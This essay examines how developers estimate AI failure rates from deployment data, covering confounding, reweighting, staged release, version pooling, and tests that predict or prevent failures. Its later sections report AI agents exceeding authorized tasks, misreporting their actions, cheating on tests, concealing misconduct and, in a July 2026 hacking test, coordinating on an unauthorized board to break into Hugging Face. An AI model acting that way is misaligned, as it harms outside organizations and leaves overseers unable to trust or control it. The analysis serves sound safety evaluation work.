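Some people also choose a model for what it allows. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about models that people can run themselves, found that 26 of the 34 remarks classified as being about censorship objected to it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to outright refusals and were more willing to use a chatbot again if they thought it had complied. A strict model may therefore lose some of its most demanding users to a permissive one, which would exaggerate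 the difference in safety between them.

Users' attachment to a model can have a similar effect. In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its decision to retire GPT-4o after some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. If the most attached users then stayed with GPT-4o, its conversations would show more emotional reliance than a newer model's, even if the two models behaved identically.

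Developers also decide who can use a model. Trout and colleagues describe how Anthropic at first restricted access to its Mythos-class models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so that defenders could repair their systems before a wider release. A vetted security team may often request attack code without harming anyone, so the team's use of a model would be a poor guide to what the public would do with it.

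### Comparing within groups and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to compare the models separately for each group of users. In the example, this shows that the new model is better with both ordinary and hostile users. The method assumes that the groups capture every difference between the models' users that affects failures.

It also requires enough failures in every group. With 10 million conversations per model, the developer would expect 109 failures from the old model and about 154 from the new one, but only 9 and 3.5 of those would come from ordinary users. As calculated earlier, reliably detecting a twofold difference takes about 69 failures from the two models combined, so she would have good evidence about hostile users but very little about ordinary ones.

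Anthropic's March report shows how comparing users on similar tasks can change a result. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. When Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrow task, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap rose to 4. The remaining gap may mean that people learn to use Claude better, but early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who had little success may have left.

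Accounting for another factor doesn't always bring an analyst closer to the right answer. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) describes how to construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time the analyst adds another factor.

*Reweighting* combines the groups into one figure by applying each model's failure rates to the same fixed population:

**adjusted rate = sum over groups of (share of the fixed population × failure rate in the group)**

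The new model's adjusted failure rate is half the old model's, whether the fixed population is the old model's users or the new model's. With the old model's users, the new model's adjusted rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.45 per million, compared with 10.9 for the old model. With the new model's users, the old model's adjusted rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7 per million, compared with 15.35 for the new model.

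The choice of population matters more when a model is better for one group and worse for another. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes this situation from confounding. Suppose a third model fails 0.1 times per million conversations with ordinary users and 120 times per million with hostile ones. If 10% of conversations are with hostile users, its overall rate is 12.09, worse than the old model's 10.9. If only 1% are, its overall rate is about 1.3, better than the old model's 1.99. The developer of such a model should report both groups' rates, because a bank's internal assistant and a free public chatbot will have very different users.

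### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting needs a label for each conversation, and hostile intent is hard to label. An attacker may claim to be a nurse, and a real nurse may ask about lethal doses. Suppose a classifier recognizes only half of the hostile conversations and labels the rest ordinary:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share labeled hostile | 5% | 15% |
| Failures per million, labeled hostile | 100 | 50 |
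| Failures per million, labeled ordinary | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Overall rate, adjusted to the old model's labeled shares | 10.9 | 11.3 |

The adjusted figures still make the new model look slightly worse because reweighting can't correct for a difference that the labels don't show. Unrecognized hostile conversations make up about 5% of the old model's "ordinary" group and 18% of the new model's.

Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough if the hostile users had changed. If the new model's hostile users are more skilled than the old model's, its failure rate with them will be higher for that reason alone.

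Outsiders have even less information about users. OpenAI breaks down its published usage data by self-reported age and by whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. Its analysis of how people's use changes over time excludes banned users and anyone under 18, two groups that matter a great deal for safety. Gender may not even predict what people talk about, let alone what they intend. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as Chatterji's, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. None of the differences it found between men's and women's topics remained significant after statistical correction.

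Privacy protections limit what developers' own researchers can do. OpenAI removed account identifiers from the conversations in its replay study, so researchers could not connect one person's conversations. If an attacker split a dangerous request across ten harmless-looking chats, researchers would see ten ordinary conversations. Researchers can sometimes connect data with privacy-preserving methods, as Anthropic did when it matched about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude. However, that approach relied on people answering a survey, which few attackers are likely to do.

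Reweighting also can't represent a kind of use that didn't exist before. To make old conversations resemble current use, an analyst weights each one by the share of use its kind makes up now, divided by the share it made up then. If a kind of conversation has grown from 1% of use to 5%, each old example counts five times, but if its old share was zero, there are no examples to weight. Similarly, for forecasting rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but warn that this won't help if a model's new abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

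After release, the developer can compare the old and new models on the uses they share and report the new use separately. Suppose the new model can also control a web browser and fails 40 times per million browser tasks. The old model has no corresponding rate, so the developer would have to compare the 40 with something else, such as how often people make the same mistakes when they do the tasks themselves.

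### Random assignment and staged release

With *random assignment*, the developer runs both models at the same time and randomly chooses which one each user gets, so she doesn't need to measure intent. If the groups are large, they will have about the same share of attackers, students and users with any other trait, even one nobody has recorded. Because the models run at the same time, both groups also experience the same holidays and tax deadlines.

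If 30% of use is hostile, she should see about 30.7 failures per million conversations with the old model and 15.35 with the new one. Over 1.5 million conversations with each model, that comes to about 46 failures for the old model and 23 for the new one. The total is 69, which is the number she needs if failures are independent.

The method assumes that people stay with the model they are assigned. Suppose hostile users assigned to the new model open second accounts and have half of their conversations with the old model. The group assigned to the new model will then have 22.85 failures per million, and the new model will seem to prevent about a quarter of failures instead of half. The method also assumes that the groups don't influence each other, which is false if someone in one group finds a working attack and posts it on a forum that the other group reads.

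The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because the developer has to keep giving half of her users the model she suspects is more dangerous. The result applies only to the people who use the service during the experiment, so it doesn't show what the failure rate will be a year later.

A *staged release* gives the new model to, say, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If the developer chooses the first 1% at random and leaves the rest on the old model, she is running a randomized experiment that exposes few people to an unexpected flaw. If the first users are volunteers, paying customers or vetted partners, she has to assume that later users will resemble them. In the example, if only 1% of the first users' conversations were hostile, the new model would fail about once per million conversations in the first stage and 15 times as often after full release.

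The first stage may also be too short for attackers to find out what works, and too small to reveal rare failures. If a service has 100 million conversations a day, a 1% stage handles 1 million of them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would then appear in that stage about once every ten days.

### When the model changes its users

All these remedies correct for the change in users, but the model may have caused some of it. People learn what a model can do and change how they use it. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If the failure rate per message stayed the same, users would encounter 50% more failures a day.

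It is hard to tell how much of such a change is due to the model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time and asked it more questions about health and mental health. The range widened markedly after GPT-4o came out. GPT-4o may have caused this, but people may also have been getting used to chatbots in general. An earlier report by Anthropic notes that changes in how people used Claude coincided with better models, new features and a broader group of users.

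The design of a product may matter more than the model. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Across all kinds of work, Claude Code sessions left more decisions to the model than chats did, even when both used the same class of model. A user who gives one instruction and waits has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

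Failures can also become rarer as users adapt. Trout and colleagues combined several public measures into an index of AI incidents and an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They attribute the drop partly to better technology and partly to people learning where AI works reliably.

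The evidence for that decline is weak. It consists of three annual figures, and the incident index mixes lawsuits, banned accounts and reports of illegal content. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions grew almost as fast as ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025, so the number per message fell by only 12.5%.

Whether to adjust for a change in users depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out whether the new model is safer with the same users, she should hold the mix of users fixed, as reweighting does. To find out whether releasing it reduced failures, she should compare its failures with those that would have occurred if she had kept the old model.

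In the example, the release's effect on the failure rate depends on why hostile use rose to 30%. If hostile use would have risen that far without the release, the old model would have failed 30.7 times per million conversations, so the release halved the rate. But suppose hostile use would otherwise have reached only 15%, and the rest of the increase came from scammers who heard that the new model writes better emails. The old model would then have failed 15.85 times per million, so the release made almost no difference. If hostile use would have reached only 12%, the old model would have failed 12.88 times per million, so the release increased the failure rate even though the new model is safer with every kind of user.

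A developer can also hide a harm by accident if she groups conversations by something the model influences. Suppose that, with both the old model and the new one, emotional conversations fail 100 times per million and other conversations never fail. The new model steers people toward personal matters, so emotional conversations rise from 5% to 10% of all conversations, and the overall failure rate rises from 5 to 10 per million. Reweighting to the old share of emotional conversations would bring the new model's rate back down to 5 and hide the increase. She can avoid this if she groups users by what they did before they had the new model.

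A randomized experiment captures this effect if it lasts long enough for people to change their habits. But it misses the effect of the new model's reputation, because it randomly divides the scammers attracted by that reputation between the two models. To measure that effect, the developer could release the new model in some randomly chosen countries and keep the old one in others. But with only a few dozen countries, chance differences between them could easily hide a change in rare failures, and scammers can disguise which country they are in.

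## When the model changes or the warning is acted on

Even a randomized comparison of two models is valid only while both stay unchanged. A deployed model includes its weights, its standing instructions (the *system prompt*), its tools, the filters that block some replies, and the monitoring that can stop its work. A developer can change any of these without changing the model's name. Suppose a model writes a dangerous reply in 1 of 10,000 conversations and a filter misses a tenth of them, so a dangerous reply reaches users in 1 of 100,000 conversations. If the developer improves the filter so that it misses only a twentieth, the rate falls to 1 in 200,000, although the weights are the same.

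OpenAI made several such changes in the autumn of 2026. *Deployment safety*, its index of safety documents, lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) updated the safety document for GPT-6 Astra, released 26 days earlier, with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. In November, OpenAI let all organizations use its voice model, GPT-Live, to place phone calls, according to its *Changelog*. A forecast based on typed chats would not cover the agents or the calls.

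Customers also change the system through the instructions they give it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may stop and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear, and that customers can instruct it to make reversible assumptions and keep working. Two companies that give the same model different instructions could therefore get different rates of unauthorized actions.

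Safeguards can affect a model's failures as much as its weights do. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the same weights would have caused the incident in the test setup but not in the public products. A forecast should therefore specify the whole setup, and the developer should start a new count of failures whenever an important part of it changes.

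### How long a version lasts

Developers replace models quickly. In the table below, the first date comes from the model's name and falls on or shortly before its release. The second is the shutdown date for programs that call the model directly, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list by OpenAI.

| Model | Date in name | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months |
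| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | Nearly 15 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | Over 16 months |

A model is the main choice for a shorter time. *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, a blog post by the consultancy gend.co, gives February 13, 2026 as the date GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT, about six months after its release. Anthropic lists earliest retirement dates for its current models, and these appear to be a year after release. Judging by those dates, it released five Opus models between February 5 and September 22, 2026, an average of 57 days apart.

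Whether 57 days is long enough depends on the failure and on how much people use the model. As calculated earlier, to reliably detect a twofold difference between two models, a developer needs enough conversations to expect about 23 failures from the safer one. The next table shows how long that takes if she can grade every conversation correctly and failures are independent.

| Safer model's failure rate | 100 million conversations a day | 1 million conversations a day |
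|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.3 days | 230 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 230 days | 63 years |

The largest services can therefore collect enough conversations to compare models on fairly rare failures before the next release. Harms outside the chat window take longer to become known. The Australian public learned of the Medicare break-in after 97 days, by which time Anthropic would typically have released another Opus model.

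Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can test it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies, but it has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models but can shut one down sooner over safety concerns, so the record could be shortest for the models with the worst failures.

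### When old evidence counts for a new version

If each version's record is too short, the developer may want to combine it with the records of earlier versions. Suppose four earlier versions each had 10 million graded conversations and failed 2, 3, 4 and 7 times per million. The new version has had 1 million conversations and 10 failures.

With *no pooling*, she uses only the new version's data and estimates 10 failures per million conversations. With *full pooling*, she treats all five versions as one model. Together they had 170 failures in 41 million conversations, so she estimates about 4.1 per million.

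*Partial pooling* falls between these. It uses a *hierarchical model*, which treats each version's failure rate as a draw from a distribution for the whole family. The developer estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the earlier versions, then treats them as a certain amount of extra data about the new one. For a common version of the model, the amount is

**borrowed conversations = average rate ÷ (standard deviation of the rates)²**

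Here the earlier versions average 4 failures per million conversations, with a standard deviation of about 2 per million after allowing for chance. The formula gives 1 million borrowed conversations, which contain 4 failures at the average rate. Adding them to the new version's 10 failures in 1 million conversations gives 14 in 2 million, an estimate of 7 per million. She borrows fewer conversations if the earlier versions differed more. The borrowed data affect the estimate less as the new version's own record grows.

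The weak point is the spread, because four versions are too few to estimate it well. If the rates follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 2 is compatible with a true one from about 1.1 to 7.5. Over that range, the estimate for the new version goes from 5.5 to 9.6 per million.

Full pooling is justified if the change can't plausibly affect the failure, such as when the developer only changes how the model formats tables. She can check this by giving both versions the same prompts many times and comparing their elicitation probabilities. Partial pooling suits a family of similar models if, before seeing the data, she has no reason to expect any version to be better or worse than another. If the new version has new tools, or a new kind of training that could affect the failure, she should rely only on that version's record.

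The assumption that versions are interchangeable fails when there is a trend from one version to the next. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute that included a simulated supply-chain attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The institute ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5. Averaging the rates of the two earlier models would have given a prediction of about 3% for Astra, roughly a ninth of the rate the institute found.

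Evidence from an earlier model may also help predict one failure in a later model but not another. OpenAI said its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is some reason to expect similar behavior. But when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, fabricated facts became only 20% more common, while calculator hacking more than tripled. A developer who pooled both models' records would have estimated the rate of fabricated facts roughly correctly but been far off on calculator hacking.

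For the most severe failures, we can't tell from the data whether pooling versions is justified. If five versions have each had 30 million conversations without such a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10 million for the newest version alone and 1 in 50 million with full pooling. The fivefold improvement comes entirely from assuming that all five versions have the same failure rate, and because none has failed, the counts give almost no information about how much their rates differ.

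### Warnings that prevent their own outcome

A developer who believes a warning will try to prevent the failure it predicts. Suppose she forecasts from her tests that a new model will lie about its tools in 40 of every 100,000 turns. She then retrains it, and the released model does so in 2 of every 100,000. Comparing the two figures would make her forecast look 20 times too high, even if it was right about the model she tested.

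This can make a good test look useless. Suppose she tests for 20 kinds of failure and flags 10 of them. If she did nothing, 8 of the flagged kinds and 2 of the others would occur after release. She works on all 10 flagged kinds and prevents 7 of the 8. The record then shows failures of 1 flagged kind and 2 unflagged ones, so the flagged kinds appear less likely to occur than the others. Verification bias, described earlier, instead makes tests look better than they are. Both can affect the same record, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

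OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a prominent example of a developer acting on a warning. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and had sometimes misreported its own actions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Free Press Journal) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't name.

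The model was also less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorized actions. Releasing the model might have helped some users finish more tasks and caused others to lose files, but nobody can count these cases because the public never used it.

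On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The released model therefore still had a problem related to the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

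GPT-6.2 Astra's record can't show whether the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra was right. If the new model rarely misleads users, the old one might have misled them often, or its test results might have been a false alarm. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may still have been sensible, since a developer doesn't need proof of future harm to delay a product. But the case isn't evidence that OpenAI's tests predict failures in real use.

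### What withheld models do to a correlation

If developers regularly withhold the models with the worst scores, the correlation between test scores and later failures weakens among the models they release. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. In the National Research Council's example of military recruits, rejecting all the low scorers would have left only the small gap between middling scorers, 8% of whom did unacceptable work, and high scorers, 2% of whom did.

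Suppose the correlation between test scores and failure rates would be 0.6 if a developer released every model she trained. Test scores would then account for 36% of the variance in failure rates, which is the square of the correlation. Call that 36 units of variance, with 64 units due to everything else. If she withholds enough models with bad scores to halve the standard deviation of the scores, the 36 units fall to 9, because variance scales with the square of the standard deviation, while the 64 units stay the same. Test scores now account for 9 of 73 units, or about 12%, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.35.

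For an original correlation r and a spread reduced to a fraction u of its old value, the general formula is

**new correlation = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)**

It assumes that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and that the developer chose models by this score alone.

If scores follow a bell curve, she would have to hold back about the worst-scoring three-quarters of models to halve the spread. Holding back the worst tenth would reduce the correlation only from 0.6 to 0.53. Shelving one model therefore has little effect, but a developer may also reject many unannounced intermediate versions during training. Someone who knows the spread of all the scores can reverse the formula to recover the original correlation. Outsiders usually can't, because developers seldom publish scores for models they reject.

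The small number of models also makes the correlation hard to estimate. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.5 across 10 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. The test could be an excellent predictor, or models with better scores could fail slightly more often. To have an 80% chance of showing that the correlation differs from zero, she would need about 20 models if the true value is 0.6, and about 60 if range restriction has lowered it to 0.35. A model family with one release every 57 days would take more than nine years to produce 60 models. The models would also have to be independent of one another, which successive versions from the same company are not.

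Researchers can study more models by including those from several companies, but then the users differ as well as the models. Researchers can also learn more from each model by comparing many kinds of failure, as the replay study did.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their failure rate in production. But models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so such a test could help a developer choose between two models even though its failure rates are wrong.

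### Training against a test

Test results can become a worse guide to real failures if the developer uses the test to guide training. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 40 of every 100,000 turns. Ten of those turns involve a broken search tool, the only situation the test covers, and the other 30 involve files or code. The model fails the test 20% of the time. The developer trains it on similar examples until it fails only 1% of the time, and lies about broken search tools become 20 times rarer in real use too. If the rest of the model's behavior doesn't change, the total falls only to 30.5 per 100,000. A forecaster who assumed that real failures would fall by the same factor as test failures would expect 2 per 100,000.

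The training in this example removed nearly a quarter of the lies. But the score, which had been a sample of the model's honesty, afterwards mostly measured the training.

Scores can also become less predictive of real behavior when nobody trains on the test, because newer models tend to recognize tests more often. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so thezvi argues that similar scores for the two models suggest the newer one may be worse. That is possible, but the study of warnings shows that awareness can also make behavior look worse in a test than it is in real use.

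Developers replace tests that have become too easy, and building the new test from prompts that older models failed can exaggerate a new model's improvement. OpenAI built the difficult prompts in its GPT-5.2 safety document around cases that its existing models had not handled well. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts are the same. On a test built from the old model's 100 failures, the old model will fail every prompt and the new one only 20%, although they are equally reliable on the full set.

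Changing a test also makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment evaluations less than three weeks after releasing the model, but it published Astra's results on the new versions as well as the old. Readers can use both sets of results to tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the test.

### Forecasts that can still be scored

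A developer can avoid much of this confusion by making the forecast after the last fix. Before release, she seals the forecast and a description of the weights, instructions, tools and filters, either by registering them or by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file. If she changes the filter three weeks after release, she scores the forecast on those three weeks and makes a new one for the new setup. This tests the forecast for the model people used, but it does not test the early warnings that led to the fixes.

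A developer can make *conditional forecasts*, one for each option she is considering. She might predict 40 failures per 100,000 turns if she releases the model unchanged, 5 if she retrains it, and 1 if she also adds a filter. After release, she can check only the forecast for the option she chose. If she always retrains when the forecast for the unchanged model is high, she will never find out whether those high forecasts are accurate.

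She can partly fill the gap by running the withheld model in a simulated deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains such a forecast, based on the work of the company's own coding agents. According to the summary in Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many warnings of severe misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 tasks. Running GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tasks would show whether its bad results in other tests extended to ordinary work, though this would still be a comparison between tests.

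For mild failures, such as asking for needless confirmation, she could release the model with a few of the flagged problems, chosen at random, left unfixed and count how often each occurs. This would measure how often her warnings come true when she doesn't act on them. Leaving severe problems unfixed would be indefensible, so she would have to assume that her tests predict severe failures as well as they predict mild ones.

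*Held-out tests* can reveal whether training has made a test score unreliable. The developer keeps some scenarios from everyone who trains the model. It is best to hold out whole kinds of scenario, because new wordings of familiar ones are too easy. If the model fails 1% of the scenarios used in training and 15% of the held-out ones, it has learned to be honest mainly in scenarios like those it was trained on.

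A held-out test becomes less reliable if a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 10%, and she tests each on the same 200 held-out prompts. By luck, the best-scoring version will fail only about 6% of the prompts on average. If she releases that version and reports 6%, she understates its failure rate, even though no one trained on the prompts. She needs a second held-out set that she uses only once, after choosing the version to release.

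## Near misses and case studies as substitutes for counts

Even a carefully sealed forecast needs outcomes to compare it with, and the most severe failures may not happen once in a model's lifetime. Investigators in other fields then turn to *precursors*, milder or intercepted events that they take as a sign of how likely a severe failure is. Reactor cores are almost never damaged, so since 1979 the US nuclear regulator has studied lesser faults, such as a backup generator that doesn't start, and estimated the chance that each would have led to core damage. The calculation is

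**severe failure rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes severe**

Suppose agents try to enter a system without permission in 100 of every million tasks, and 1 in 1,000 attempts causes severe harm. Severe harm then occurs once in 10 million tasks. In a million tasks, a developer would probably see no severe harm, but she would see about 100 attempts, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%. The fraction of attempts that cause severe harm is much harder to estimate. If she knows only that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the severe failure rate could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million.

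A near miss can show which barrier stopped the harm. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the software's maintainer refused it, but one refusal is weak evidence about what the next maintainer would do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but states that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

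### When a milder event can stand in for a severe one

Medical researchers call a substitute outcome a *surrogate endpoint*. They use surrogates because patients may take years to die of a disease, while blood test results can change in weeks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To meet this criterion, the surrogate must be related to the outcome and must also capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value face the same risk.

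The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a treatment can reduce a warning sign and still increase deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress extra beats, to save lives. The trial compared the drugs with placebos in 1,498 patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. Besides suppressing extra beats, the drugs affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

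For a language model, the "treatment" might be a round of retraining. Suppose it cuts a precursor, attempted break-ins, from 100 to 20 per million tasks, mostly by eliminating clumsy attempts. If the chance that an attempt causes severe harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, severe harm doubles from 1 to 2 cases per 10 million tasks, even though attempts fall by 80%.

Concealment could also make precursors harder to interpret, because a fall in observed misconduct could mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR was reassured that this conduct was so easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed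 much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

Checking Prentice's criterion directly requires data on the severe outcome, which the developer lacks. She can check it for a moderately severe outcome, for example by testing whether models that exceed their instructions more often also delete more files. She then has to assume the relation holds for worse harms.

### The accident pyramid

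In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers later drew these numbers as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

Critics reply that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. Better gloves may prevent hundreds of cut fingers at an oil refinery without making an explosion less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of such disasters.

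The ratio can also change when mild and severe events are of the same general kind. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives an example from a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

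OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) uses a severity scale for coding agents on which level 4, the worst, means harmful action as part of a broader plan. As of June 2026, only artificial tests had ever triggered that rating, so OpenAI could not estimate how many level-3 actions to expect for each level-4 one.

The pyramid may still fit agents better than it fits refineries, because trying too hard to finish a task can lead an agent both to cheat and to attack an outside company. METR (2026) had already published a catalog of agent incidents, graded by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the catalog contains 44 incidents and that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. These incidents were a reason to expect more overreach, but nobody could tell from them how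 often it would end in an attack.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents it had meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

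One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and METR had both published test results for it on June 26. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, Sol found stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The tests had therefore correctly indicated the type of misconduct that followed.

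OpenAI's card and METR's evaluation gave little idea of how serious the misconduct could become. OpenAI said in the card that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, and METR had focused on what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do. The attack doesn't prove OpenAI's statement wrong, because hundreds of agents pooled their work and Sol was not mainly responsible. But the card's forecasts of misconduct came from replays of chats and employees' coding work, which had little in common with hundreds of agents sharing ways to cheat on a hacking test.

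The main cause of the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The most relevant warnings about that model came from training and earlier test runs. The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw examples of both |
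| June 26 | Took control of a shared internal server | Responders found this out on July 5 |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | An alert led responders to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 5–8 | Rebuilt the message board after OpenAI repaired the server | The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
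| July 19–20 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to the attack |

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. Similarly, AISI reports that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Investigators learned several things only after the incidents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environments, and that this behavior had become more common during one training run. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its old test records and reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest case dated from April, three months before anyone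 at Anthropic looked.

Employees' limited use of a long-running model in their ordinary work also revealed new kinds of failure that tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Those tests may catch the same failures next time, but that wouldn't show that they can predict new ones.

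### Whether the attack was a test result or an outcome

Because the attack happened during a test, it was elicited behavior and not a deployment failure. But it also counts as an outcome because it did real harm to Hugging Face.

Whether the attack counts as an outcome or a test result depends on the question. If a researcher asks whether the June tests predicted Sol's later conduct, the attack is an outcome, and the exposure is the set of July test runs. If she asks how Sol will behave in ChatGPT, the attack is a test result, and she must allow for the difference in conditions. If she counts it as both, the test will seem to have predicted an outcome when the two are the same event. The Medicare break-in raises the same problem.

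OpenAI later tested part of the difference in conditions by running agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in its products. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold. If the rate fell from 2% of impossible hacking tasks to 0.02%, for example, and customers set 10,000 such tasks a day, there would still be two break-ins a day.

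Exposure is hard to compare between laboratories. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access in its three cases to a configuration error. Most of Anthropic's other runs may have had no route to an outside system, so they would add little to the exposure.

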